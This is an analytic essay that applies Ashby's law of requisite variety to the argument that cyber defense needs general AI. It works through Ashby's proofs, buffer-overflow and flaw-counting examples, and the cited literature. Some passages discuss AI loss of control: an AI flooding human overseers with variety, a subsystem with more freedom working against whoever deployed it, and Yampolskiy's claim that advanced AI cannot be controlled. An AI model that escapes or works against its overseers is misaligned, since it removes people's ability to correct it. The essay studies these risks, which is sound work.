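# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the case for general AI in defense

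## The law and the argument built on it

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which is how anything from a thermostat to a government keeps some quantity within limits while outside events disturb it. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which he wrote for biologists and psychologists who knew no mathematics beyond elementary algebra. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby wanted to know what principles a doctor must follow to restore normal function to a sick patient, but he took "all possible machines" as his subject, so his results apply as readily to a ship or an army as to a brain.

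Under Ashby's law, a regulator with few responses can hold a system steady only against a limited range of disturbances. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) cautions that this is a mathematical theorem, not a physical law. It was derived from assumptions rather than observation and holds wherever they do, so anyone who applies it to a new case has to check them.

A thermostat that controls only a heater has two responses, on and off. Turning the heater on in cold weather and off in mild weather keeps the room comfortable. In a heat wave, neither response cools the room, so choosing between them more skillfully doesn't help. An air conditioner would add a third response and fix that problem, but the house would still have no way to dry the air during a damp spell.

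Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use the same device to show less obvious ways a system can fall short. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will fail however good its heater is. So will a heating system whose owner has set it never to run at full power. They distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will actually do, its effective variety, and hold that only effective variety counts for Ashby's law. A security tool that a company owns but never switches on therefore adds nothing to the company's effective variety.

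They use "variety" more loosely than Ashby in one respect, because they also describe a heater too weak for a blizzard as short of variety. Ashby counts how many different moves a regulator has, and a regulator can have many moves but lack the right one. A stronger heater with the same two settings would keep the room warm but have no more variety by his count.

### The terms, applied to security

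Ashby's vocabulary applies to security with little change. Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, give the simple example of a public kiosk for online shopping. An attacker can infect the kiosk, and its owner protects it by rebooting it to a clean state.

Variety is the number of distinguishable states or moves in a set. A kiosk that is either clean or infected has a variety of two. Writers often express variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of that number, so two states make one bit and eight states make three. A disturbance is an event that would push the protected system out of its acceptable range. In security, this is usually an attack. The regulator chooses responses to disturbances to keep outcomes acceptable. Here the regulator is the defender, which may be a person, a program or a whole company.

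Each outcome depends on both a disturbance and a response. Ashby listed the outcomes in a grid, the outcome table, with one entry for each pair. The acceptable set contains the outcomes the defender can tolerate; for the kiosk, it contains only "clean". Requisite variety is the least variety of responses that could keep every outcome in the acceptable set.

Rebooting protects the kiosk until someone installs malware that survives a reboot. Against that malware, the owner has no response that leads to an acceptable outcome in the table, just as the thermostat had none in the heat wave.

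A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to affect it. Active regulation is defense that detects a particular disturbance and selects a response to it, as the kiosk's owner does. A structural constraint is a fixed feature of the system that gives many different attacks the same outcome without a separate response to each. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain, such as filtering spam or classifying malware, however capable it is there. General AI is a system that can take on most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

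### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument from Ashby's law to general AI is short.

1. Attackers with general AI can produce a very large variety of attacks.
2. A defender can keep outcomes acceptable only if its variety matches that of the attacks.
3. A collection of narrow systems has too little variety.
4. Only general AI can supply the rest.

Therefore defense against such attackers needs general AI.

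If all four premises hold, it follows that general AI is necessary for defense, though it might still not be sufficient. Ashby's theorem is relevant only to premise 2. The other three premises are claims about what attackers and AI systems can do, which a theorem from 1956 could not establish.

For the argument to work, "large" in premise 1 has to mean a variety of attacks that is too great for narrow systems but still within reach of general ones. According to Adams and colleagues, a system fully exposed to the internet faces disturbances whose variety has no upper bound. If that were literally true, no regulator, including general AI, could match it.

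Nobody appears to have published these four premises as a single argument about defense. The argument is assembled from partial statements, most of them written for other purposes, and some support it more strongly than others.

For premise 1, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes how generative AI widens the attack surface. When an assistant reads documents and uses tools for its user, an attacker can reach it through its software and access controls, as with any program, and also through the way its language model interprets what it reads. Repairs are harder too, because the defender has to check each one across a broad range of contexts. But this extra variety comes from the AI inside the defended system, and an attacker without AI could exploit it.

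The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is less favorable to premise 1. It found that AI had so far mostly accelerated or scaled existing methods of attack and had not created new kinds. Speed and volume strain a defender, but neither is variety in Ashby's sense. For example, a single filter rule may be enough to stop a thousand copies of one fraudulent email.

Premise 2 has the most explicit support. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) states that an active controller must contain as much variety as whatever it tries to control. Its example is a screw-handling robot that can cope with four situations and needs more variety when two new types of screw raise the number to six. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) applies this to engineered intelligence, stating that if a system's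 outputs do not match the variety of its environment, its outcomes will vary widely and it will struggle to achieve precise ones.

The 2014 paper also reports a broader principle from Bar-Yam, that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. This wording is closer to a claim about intelligence, which may be part of why the step to general AI feels natural. But the principle goes further than Ashby, who counted moves, and a controller doesn't necessarily need a complex mind to use a long list of moves.

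*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a Principia Cybernetica encyclopedia entry by the cyberneticists Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, rejects the popular claim that a controller's variety must always equal or exceed that of the disturbances. The claim leaves out buffering, which reduces variety without any action by the controller. If their correction applies to computer systems, premise 2 is too strong as stated.

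On premise 3, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that most safeguards against the misuse of AI agents are preset limits on training data, model outputs or user access. These limits depend on assumptions about what attackers have and can do, which become less reliable as agents improve and spread. This is a fair criticism of preset rules, but premise 3 has to cover every collection of narrow systems that a defender could put together, including ones that learn.

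A blog post on software operations, *There is no escape from Ashby's Law*, comes closer, using the example of a broomstick balanced on a hand. A hand that can move only forward and back cannot correct a sideways fall. The software that runs large computer services is similarly limited, because its designers cannot imagine every state the service will get into, especially those that later changes will create. When the automation fails, it alerts an engineer, who can revise a mental model on the spot and fix the problem. The post therefore supports premise 3, but it weakens the word "only" in premise 4, because the general intelligence that fills the gap in this example is human.

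Speed is the usual reason for doubting that people can go on filling it. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which concerns AI hacking agents and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, calls the attackers' own capability "the only thing quick enough" for defense. Its evidence is more encouraging for defenders than that phrase suggests. Across 23 contests between attacking and defending agents, the defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep services available and prevent every intrusion. In deployments, defending agents built on language models cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration.

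These figures show that AI agents help defenders, but not that generality is the reason. A model that a small manufacturer can run on its own premises matched the defensive results of a frontier model, and in one complex scenario it detected the attacker ten times faster. If defenders were limited by a lack of general ability, the frontier model should have done better.

### What others have drawn from the law

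Work that does start from Ashby's law has reached conclusions quite different from premise 4. Adams and colleagues, who found no earlier academic work applying cybernetics to cyber security, wanted to explain why defenders never get ahead of attackers. Attackers scan a system, find a flaw and exploit it; defenders detect the attack, analyze it and patch the flaw; and the attackers scan again. To show what Ashby's law implies for this contest, they work through one of his exercises. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. His intelligence arrives through ten signalers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of what he needs, so complete regulation is impossible however talented he is.

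On this account, network defenders are in the general's position. As systems grow more complex, the regulator needs more variety, and there is always some exploit that no defender knows about. Adams and colleagues conclude that a "detect then mitigate" strategy is inherently unstable.

So far this resembles premises 1 to 3 without the AI. But while the conclusion of the four-premise argument is that the defender should acquire a stronger regulator, they concluded from the law that the system under attack should be redesigned. They would use firewalls and access controls to reduce the variety that reaches the system, and they would make the system itself keep changing. If a defender replaces its encryption keys faster than anyone can crack one, the attacker becomes the one with too few moves. They admit that neither measure is complete. The Stuxnet malware compromised a system isolated from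 outside networks, and a public web server has to keep something fixed so that legitimate users can find it.

In work on the control of AI, people become the regulator and AI becomes the source of disturbances. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give four conditions: an entity must be able to set and revise its goals, and it must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, requisite variety, and subsystems whose goals align well enough with its own. AI can upset the third condition by flooding the environment with variety. Courts, for example, face fake evidence that takes little effort to generate and a great deal to check. In an extreme case, they write, AIs could introduce more variety than any human system could deal with.

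Two of their other points count against handing defense to AI quickly, even though the argument so far seems to support it. First, adding AI does not always add variety. The payments company Klarna gave two-thirds of its customer service chats to AI assistants and shrank its workforce, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. Second, variety often trades off against alignment, since a subsystem with more freedom of action has more ways to work against whoever deployed it.

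A related worry is that people may think too slowly to oversee an AI system. Suppose the system reports honestly, spots every problem, and refers each decision it is unsure of to a human team. The team can answer only so many questions an hour, so if the questions multiply as the system grows, the team loses control even though the AI never resists it. That may not happen, because the number of important decisions might stay level, or a finite set of instructions might settle most of them in advance.

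Yampolskiy (2020) is the most pessimistic. In *On Controllability of AI*, he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, using a self-improving superintelligence as his test case. He grants that narrow systems can be different, because one can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe line by line. If he is right about general systems, a defender who deploys one must handle disturbances from that system as well as from the attackers.

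Testing the argument starts with premise 2 because it rests on a theorem, and the proof shows what conditions a defender's situation must meet before the theorem applies. Premise 1 comes next and depends on how attacks are counted, particularly whether a million variants of one attack are a million disturbances or one. The argument depends most on another question about premise 2, which is whether fixed features of a system's design can reduce the variety a defender has to match, first in principle and then in the record against real attackers. Opponents who watch and adapt pose a challenge to premises 1 and 2 together. Premises 3 and 4, on narrow and general AI, come last because they matter only to the extent that structural constraints leave work for active regulation to do.

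## What Ashby proved and the conditions he needed

Ashby derived his law from a game between two players. D stands for the source of disturbances, and R stands for the regulator. Both can see a table of outcomes, written as letters. D picks a row first. R, knowing the row, then picks a column, and the letter where the two cross is the outcome. R wins if that letter is the target, say *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
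|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table, R always wins by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. Every row also contains a *b* and a *c*, so R can hold the outcome at any of the three, which Ashby calls complete control.

His second table is larger and less regular.

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ | Replies that give *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
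| 1 | b | d | a | a | γ or δ |
| 2 | a | d | a | d | α or γ |
| 3 | d | a | a | a | β, γ or δ |
| 4 | d | b | a | b | only γ |
| 5 | d | a | b | d | only β |

R can still force an *a* whatever D does. But D can always prevent a *b* by picking row 2 or row 3, and no row contains a *c*. The third column reads *a, a, a, a, b*, so if D never plays row 5, R can answer all four remaining disturbances with γ and get an *a* each time, without looking at D's move.

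When an outcome appears twice in one column, R can meet two disturbances with the same move. Ashby could say little in general about how many moves R needs unless he limited this repetition, so he began with tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice.

### The proof

The table Ashby used for the proof has nine rows and three columns. The letters on the far right, outside the table, show one set of choices that R could make.

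| D's move | α | β | γ | R's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | takes k |
| 2 | k | e | f | takes k |
| 3 | m | k | a | takes k |
| 4 | b | b | b | takes b |
| 5 | c | q | c | takes c |
| 6 | h | h | m | takes h |
| 7 | j | d | d | takes j |
| 8 | a | p | j | takes j |
| 9 | l | n | h | takes h |

Letters repeat within rows but never within a column (α, β or γ). R must choose one response to each of D's moves, and so marks one letter in every row. The marked letters are the outcomes that will occur if D eventually tries every move. The question is how few different letters R can mark.

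Each letter appears at most once in each of the three columns, so R can mark it at most three times. R has nine rows to mark, so at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes must occur. With r rows and c columns, at least r/c different outcomes must occur.

Ashby reached the same bound by working down the table row by row. R marks *k* in row 1, then has to change columns to find another *k* in row 2, and again in row 3. By row 4, R has used every column, and returning to any of them produces a new letter.

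R cannot reach the lower bound in this table. No two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so those five rows produce five different outcomes whatever R chooses. The choices on the far right keep the total to five, using only *k*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *j*. Ashby ignored this gap on purpose because he wanted the least variety that any table of that shape could allow with the most favorable arrangement of letters.

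In bits, the division becomes a subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

For nine disturbances and three responses, this is about 3.17 − 1.58 = 1.58 bits, or three outcomes again. A regulator that always makes the same move has a V(R) of zero, so the outcomes vary as much as the disturbances do. With two moves it can at best halve the number of outcomes, and with three it can at best cut it to a third. Ashby summed this up in the line people usually quote, that only variety can destroy variety.

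### Probabilities instead of counts

Counting rows gives equal weight to a disturbance that arrives daily and one that arrives once a century. Ashby therefore gave a second proof using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that takes frequency into account. The entropy of n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n bits, the same as their variety, and it is lower if some are more likely than others. H(D) is the uncertainty about the disturbance, and H(D given R) is the uncertainty that remains after learning R's move. E is the outcome.

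In a column without repeats, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. For someone who knows which column R picked, the outcome is therefore at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

H(E given R) ≥ H(D given R).

The rest is bookkeeping. The joint uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever of them one learns first, so

H(D) + H(R given D) = H(R) + H(D given R).

Replacing the last term with the larger H(E given R) gives

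H(D) + H(R given D) ≤ H(R) + H(E given R).

The right-hand side is now the joint uncertainty about R and E, which cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Therefore

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R given D) − H(R).

Online copies of Ashby's book often print > where this needs ≥. The difference matters, because a strict inequality would make perfect regulation impossible.

H(R given D) measures how unpredictable R's move is to someone who knows the disturbance. It is zero for a regulator that follows a fixed rule, and the formula then has the same form as the one for counts. Any randomness in R's choice raises the floor. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, point out that H(R) − H(R given D) is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, or how much R's moves reveal about D's. So the uncertainty a regulator can remove is limited by how closely its moves track the disturbances,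 however many moves it has.

Suppose a defender has eight responses and faces eight equally likely attacks, which amount to three bits of uncertainty. If it identifies each attack and uses a different response for each, the floor on outcome entropy is zero. If it picks responses at random, H(R) and H(R given D) are both three bits and cancel out, so the floor is three bits, no better than doing nothing. If it can tell only which of two families of four an attack belongs to, its responses carry one bit of information about the attack and the floor is two bits. Counting a defender's tools therefore overstates its variety unless the defender can also tell when to use each one.

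### When outcomes repeat

Having proved the law for tables without repeats, Ashby relaxed the condition. Suppose the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column. R can then mark a given letter k times in each of c columns, or kc times in all, so the r rows need at least r/(kc) different letters. In bits,

V(O) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R).

With k = 1 the middle term vanishes and the original law returns. A small table shows what the term can do.

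| D's move | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | a | c |
| 3 | b | a |
| 4 | c | a |

With four disturbances and two responses, there would be at least two outcomes if no outcome repeated within a column. But *a* appears twice in each column, which lowers the minimum to 4/(2 × 2) = 1. R achieves this minimum by choosing α for the first two rows and β for the other two.

The entropy version changes in the same way. If the outcome can be up to K bits less uncertain than the disturbance once R's move is known, the lower bound on H(E) falls by K bits. For a defender, K represents the effect of structural constraints, such as a kiosk's design that lets one reboot restore the same clean state after any of a thousand different infections.

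All these formulas put a floor under the number of outcomes, but a regulator usually wants to know how many responses it needs. If every outcome has to lie in the acceptable set, and V(A) is the variety of that set, then V(O) cannot be larger than V(A). Rearranging gives

V(R) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(A).

If there are 1,024 possible disturbances, no outcome repeats within a column, and only one outcome is acceptable, R needs at least 1,024 responses. If four outcomes are acceptable and each can appear 16 times in a column, the minimum falls from 1,024 responses (ten bits) to 16 (four bits). Only repeats of acceptable outcomes lower the minimum, so a column in which every disturbance leads to the same unacceptable outcome doesn't help R.

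### What the derivation takes for granted

R has information about D's move before it chooses its own. Ashby specified that a disturbance first threatens, R then converts it into a response, and the two act together to produce the outcome. A mouse regulates in this way when it sees a cat and reaches its hole before the cat strikes.

Many regulators act only after a disturbance has had an effect. A thermostat in a water bath, for example, reacts to a cold flask only when the water temperature falls. Ashby showed that a regulator that gets information about disturbances only from their effects can never be perfect. Suppose two different disturbances led to the same outcome. Since R's move depends only on the outcome, R would have made the same move both times, and one column would contain the same letter twice, which the no-repeat condition forbids. So there are as many outcomes as disturbances,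 which means R has not reduced the variety.

Water baths work anyway because temperature varies continuously, so the thermostat can detect a small, harmless drop and prevent a large one. Whether a defender gets a small, harmless warning before a large loss depends on the order of moves in real attacks.

R also has to be able to act on what it knows. Ashby's general, whose signalers could bring him only a fraction of the information he needed about the enemy, can dictate orders in the next exercise at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits. Even with perfect intelligence, he could match only about a twenty-eighth of the ten million bits of maneuver he faces. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply the same idea to AI agents built on language models. They hold that what an agent can handle is limited by whichever is smaller, the range of situations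 it can tell apart or the range of actions it can take.

The table is fixed. Ashby described it as the hard external world, together with any internal matters the regulator has to accept. Uncertainty about the regulated system counts as part of the disturbances, D. If the system's starting state is unknown to R, each possible starting state adds to the variety of D, as does random noise in the system's workings. A company that has lost track of which software its machines run therefore faces more variety than the attackers alone create.

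D need not be a single event either. A cyclist copes with traffic and gusts of wind at once, and Ashby treated each combination as one value of D. The number of values grows quickly as dangers are added. Ten dangers, each independently present or absent, make 1,024 combinations.

### A necessary condition

The law gives a minimum, and a regulator that meets it can still lose.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
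|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | d | b |

R has as many moves as D, and no column repeats a letter, so the minimum number of distinct outcomes is one. R can reach that minimum by answering rows 1, 2 and 3 with β, α and γ, which always gives *b*. But if the target is *a*, R fails when D picks row 3, because no column has an *a* in that row. More columns would help only if one of them had an *a* there.

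The example also shows that outcomes can have low variety and still be bad, as on a network where every machine is always infected. Girolami and colleagues argue that, for control in general, the number of states a system can reach matters less than whether they include the desirable ones. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee success for a defender with far more moves than its attackers, whether those moves come from people, narrow AI or general AI.

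### "Owes nothing to experiment"

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". He meant that it is a fact about how letters can be arranged in a rectangular table, like the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. No invention could overturn it. Even with superhuman intelligence, R would still have only three columns in the nine-row game and could not reduce the number of outcomes below three.

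The theorem is certain because it contains no facts about any actual system. People have to find out by experiment whether a particular response to a particular attack leaves a machine clean or infected. Ashby set such experiments aside when he proved the law, but filling in the table requires them.

Ashby did not always keep the theorem separate from its application. He applied the law to Hitler, whose control over Germany, he argued, could have amounted to only "1 man-power", and added that this remained to be tested. The claim about Hitler needs testing, unlike the theorem, because it depends on what table a dictator faces. A decree that millions of people obey in the same way looks like a column with much repetition.

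Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the concept a limited tautology rather than a generally applicable law. Ashby could have accepted most of that, since he thought the simple cases were hardly worth stating. If a press photographer has twenty subjects that each need a different exposure and focus, the camera obviously needs at least twenty settings. Dewhurst's other criticism is more a problem for people who use the law than for the law itself. He warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options for effective controllers. A designer who knows only V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) will miss the option of changing how often good outcomes repeat, because the formula doesn't include it.

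### Shannon's tenth theorem

In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby recalled that he had found the law before noticing that it was related to a theorem about telephone and telegraph lines. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had published that theorem as the tenth in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

Shannon imagined a noisy line and an observer who sees both what is sent and what is received, and who sends corrections to the receiver over a second line. In his example the main line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and gets one in a hundred wrong. Correcting these roughly ten errors a second takes more than ten bits, because the receiver needs to know which digits are wrong. Someone who has seen only the received message is left with 81 bits of uncertainty a second about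 what was sent.

Shannon's theorem says that some code can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if the correction line can carry at least as much information as the receiver's uncertainty about the message, and that no code can if the line carries less. To prove the limit, Shannon showed that the uncertainty left after correction is at least the original uncertainty minus the entropy of the correction signal. This has the same form as H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). Ashby matched noise with disturbance and the correction line with the regulator. The message becomes a constant, because a regulator tries to get the same outcome every time.

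The Principia Cybernetica Web dictionary entry *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* calls the theorem an isomorph of Ashby's law, meaning that the two have the same structure. This is true only of the theorem's second half. A receiver who learns that a binary digit is wrong can always correct it by switching it to the other value, so enough information is all the receiver needs. But a regulator can know exactly which disturbance is coming and still have no column that leads to *a*.

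One of Ashby's exercises shows the difference between having enough channel capacity and having a defense. An insect faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second, so the dangers amount to at most ten bits a second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibers that each carry 20 bits a second, for a total of 2,000. By Ashby's law, the nerve has enough capacity for a full defense, but the insect still needs a useful response to each danger.

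### From the theorem to the slogan

Most people know the law as the slogan that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls, and recent work on AI repeats it. Wang and colleagues present as a theorem that complete control of a system requires the regulator's variety to equal or exceed the system's, but they leave out the condition on columns. They conclude that capability is ultimately a matter of how many states an agent can cover. *Complexity Control* (2024) has a looser version, in which the governing system needs complexity comparable to that of the larger system it governs.

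These versions omit part of what Ashby proved, and they also compare different quantities. His V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, but the slogan replaces it with the variety of the system under control. Ashby warned against this when he discussed very large systems. Larger systems tend to face more varied disturbances, since each extra part can be in an unknown state or let in outside influences. Apart from this effect, he held, size is irrelevant. A small regulator can manage an enormous system if the system faces few disturbances that matter.

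Even careful sources get the mathematics wrong. *What is a Systems Approach?* prints the inequality backward, as V(O) ≤ V(D) − V(R), which would mean that any regulator with enough moves is guaranteed to regulate well. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* states that the minimum variety of outcomes equals V(D) − V(R), or zero if that is negative. Ashby's own wording makes this mistake easy, because he too called V(D) − V(R) the minimum. It is the minimum over all tables of a given shape, but a particular table may not allow it. In the nine-row table, for example, R could reduce the outcomes only to five, not three.

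The slogan that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances is true if disturbances that can be handled by the same response are counted as one. *What is a Systems Approach?* counts them this way, and says in a footnote that this is the key assumption in any real application. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) similarly treats two states of the environment as one unless they require different behavior from the system. But this way of counting makes the slogan true by definition, and the difficulty is then in working out which disturbances need different responses.

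Another of Ashby's exercises uses the same kind of counting. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Since experience shows that this is normally enough, he asks the reader to estimate an upper limit on the disturbances that threaten the ship. The answer, 6.3 bits a second, measures at most how much of the variation in wind and water requires a different order from the bridge, not how many ways wind and water can vary.

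Merging disturbances is also less simple than it sounds. In Ashby's example, a butler expects one of three dinner guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. Two bottles are enough, since sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B. If the cellar also had brandy, Mr. C could share a drink with either of the others, but Mr. A and Mrs. B would still have no drink in common. So one cannot sort the guests into types by which of them could share a drink. The table still has an exact requisite variety, which is the smallest number of columns that together offer an acceptable outcome in every row, but finding it requires knowing the table.

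*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticizes the examples of traditional cybernetics for requiring a different reaction to every action of the environment. This is true of the no-repeat tables, but Ashby had already dropped the requirement in the same chapter, with the butler exercise and the log k term.

Heylighen and Joslyn's objection about buffering depends on the same term, which their Principia Cybernetica entry calls K. They write that the slogan "does not hold in general" because it ignores K. The algebra supports this, as in the four-row table above, where two responses gave perfect regulation against four disturbances.

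Their own example, a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons, is weaker. It has only two actions, moving at random either faster or slower, yet it copes with a complicated environment. But it chooses between them repeatedly, and Ashby allowed a response to be a whole sequence of moves. Ten choices between two actions make 1,024 possible sequences. By that count the bacterium has much more variety than two, and it is hard to say how much of its success comes from K.

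The same entry concludes that one should always try to maximize internal variety because the possible disturbances are unlimited. The theorem doesn't support this advice. It sets a lower limit on V(R) for a given table, but it doesn't cover what extra responses cost or whether the money would be better spent on changing the table.

### When a regulator falls short

A regulator with too little capacity cannot escape the limit by reorganizing itself. Ashby compared this limit to one in statistics. People had assumed that a cleverer statistician could always get more out of the same data, until Ronald Fisher showed that there was a maximum. Similarly, an ecologist with limited capacity may have to choose between controlling outbreaks of a disease and controlling their spread, because dividing his control differently does not increase the total.

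Ashby listed ways to deal with this. One can accept more outcomes, which increases V(A) in the formula for requisite variety. A company that decides it can tolerate an hour's outage, for example, needs fewer responses without adding any new defense. Ashby called this solution somewhat trivial but said it should not be forgotten. One can also enlarge the regulator, which increases V(R) and is the method that the argument for general AI relies on. Ashby said that this method should not be forgotten either, but he did not consider it in detail.

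Ashby was most interested in the remaining possibility, that the disturbances have less variety than they seem to. A first estimate usually treats the components of D as independent, so ten yes-or-no components give 1,024 combinations, or ten bits. If closer study shows that the components form five pairs, and that each component's value determines its partner's, only 32 combinations occur and a regulator with five bits may be enough. Ashby called such a dependence a constraint. In security, a constraint is a pattern among attacks. He wrote that finding one can turn "regulation impossible" into "regulation possible", and that this is the only way to do so if R's capacity is fixed.

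It is the only way if the table is fixed too. The list covers V(A), V(R) and V(D) but leaves out log k, which depends on how often acceptable outcomes repeat in the table. Ashby treated the table as given because he was thinking mainly of organisms, which have to live in the world as they find it. But a chapter earlier he remarked that while a regulator cannot simply abolish its environment, the environment "can usually be manipulated". Defenders of computer systems have even more freedom, since people designed most of the table they face.

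## How to count the attacks a defender faces

Premise 1 was that attackers with general AI can produce a very large variety of attacks. They can certainly produce a large number, but two attacks count as two in Ashby's sense only if they need different responses. The variety therefore depends on the defense as well as on the attackers.

A buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error, shows how much the count can vary. A program reserves room for 64 characters and copies an incoming message into it without checking the message's length. A longer message spills into neighboring memory, where an attacker can use it to take control of the program. Suppose programmers made this mistake at 200 places in a large program, and attackers have written a million exploits (inputs that take advantage of a flaw).

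| Defense | Exploits that one piece of work stops | Pieces of work needed | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection signature for each exploit | 1 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| A repair at each faulty place | 5,000 on average | 200 | 7.6 |
| An automatic bounds check on every copy | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

A detection signature is a string of characters that a filter uses to recognize one known exploit. A bounds check compares the length of a message with the space available for it and rejects the message if it is too long. Programmers can add bounds checks by hand at each faulty place in the code, or use a memory-safe language, which automatically checks every time data is copied.

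The attacks are the same in all three rows, so V(D) in the formula for requisite variety stays at 19.9 bits. The term for repeated outcomes, log k, changes because k is 1 with signatures and a million with the automatic check. The table counts work the defender does in advance. Once all 200 repairs are in place, nobody has to choose between them when an attack arrives.

If an AI wrote a thousand times as many exploits for these flaws, the first count would rise to a billion, but the others would stay at 200 and 1. To raise the last count, attackers would need a different kind of error, one that a bounds check doesn't stop. A daily total of new malware is therefore weak evidence for premise 1.

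Published counts of flaws are ambiguous in the same way. A CVE is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. Mozilla used to group memory errors that its own staff found in the Firefox browser under a single CVE. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each error, and they warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Wilson (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* about software updates with as many as 1,000 fixes, since some bugs are much easier to exploit than others.

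### Patterns among attacks

A bounds check reduces the defender's work by changing the outcome table. Ashby was most interested in the case where the table stays the same, but a pattern among the disturbances makes their variety lower than it first appeared.

Ashby examined repetition in more detail than any other pattern. At any minute, a cold draft, warm sunshine or a cold object put in the water may disturb a laboratory water bath. If 400 of these events occur in a year, in any order, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits. A regulator with a separate plan for each sequence would need 634 bits of variety. A machine with three rules, one for each kind of event, does the same job with about 1.6 bits. The bath's operator can build that machine once and leave it to run.

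A company that faces fake invoices, stolen passwords and infected attachments in an unpredictable order is in much the same position. An attacker who uses them in a new order hasn't created a new disturbance, unless the order matters, as it does when one step prepares for the next.

Software flaws also cluster by type. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) collects 95 vulnerabilities that an AI tool found in eight open-source projects. They belong to 39 types of weakness, and the five most common account for 38 of the 95 vulnerabilities. A defender can prepare for the common types first, though attackers may notice and turn to the others.

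Even the number of weakness types can differ from the number of responses a defender needs. Eight of the 95 flaws are SQL injections, in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command, and a project can prevent many of them at once by changing how it builds its database queries. Another eight are authorization mistakes, and each may need its own repair because the right repair depends on who should be allowed to do what.

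Repetition also affects what counts as success. Ashby compared someone who holds three lottery tickets and wins on one with someone who stands trial for murder three times and is acquitted once. Both have one good result and two bad ones, but only the lottery player is pleased overall. A defender who can restore damaged machines from backups can tolerate some losses, like the lottery player, but a defender who guards a secret fails if it is stolen even once.

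### One flaw against none

A defender who must prevent every loss looks to have a much harder task than the attacker. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the difference in logical terms. An attacker has to prove that a vulnerability exists, while a defender has to prove that everything is secure. The attacker needs only one flaw, which the defender may have missed even after repairing a thousand others.

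Suppose a defender has a 99% chance of finding and repairing each flaw, independently of the rest. With 10 flaws, the chance of repairing them all is 90%. With 100 flaws it is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. The chance of avoiding a break-in may be higher, because attackers may miss the remaining flaws too. But even a very good search can still leave a defender exposed if there are many flaws.

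The post argues that an AI defending indefinitely against a hostile AI needs, broadly speaking, all of its opponent's capabilities, because both have to understand the same systems and search them for vulnerabilities. It concludes that people cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI. This is close to the argument from Ashby's law, although the post doesn't mention the law and says that its thesis may be too strong.

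The post also contains a good objection to its own thesis. A few general measures can counter whole categories of attack, so a defender doesn't have to deal with vulnerabilities one at a time. Its example is formally verified software, whose programmers prove mathematically that certain kinds of flaw cannot occur. Mathematicians can similarly show that no even number above 2 is prime without checking each one, because all of them are divisible by 2. Writing such a proof for a program also takes different skills from hacking, so the defender may not need every capability the attacker has.

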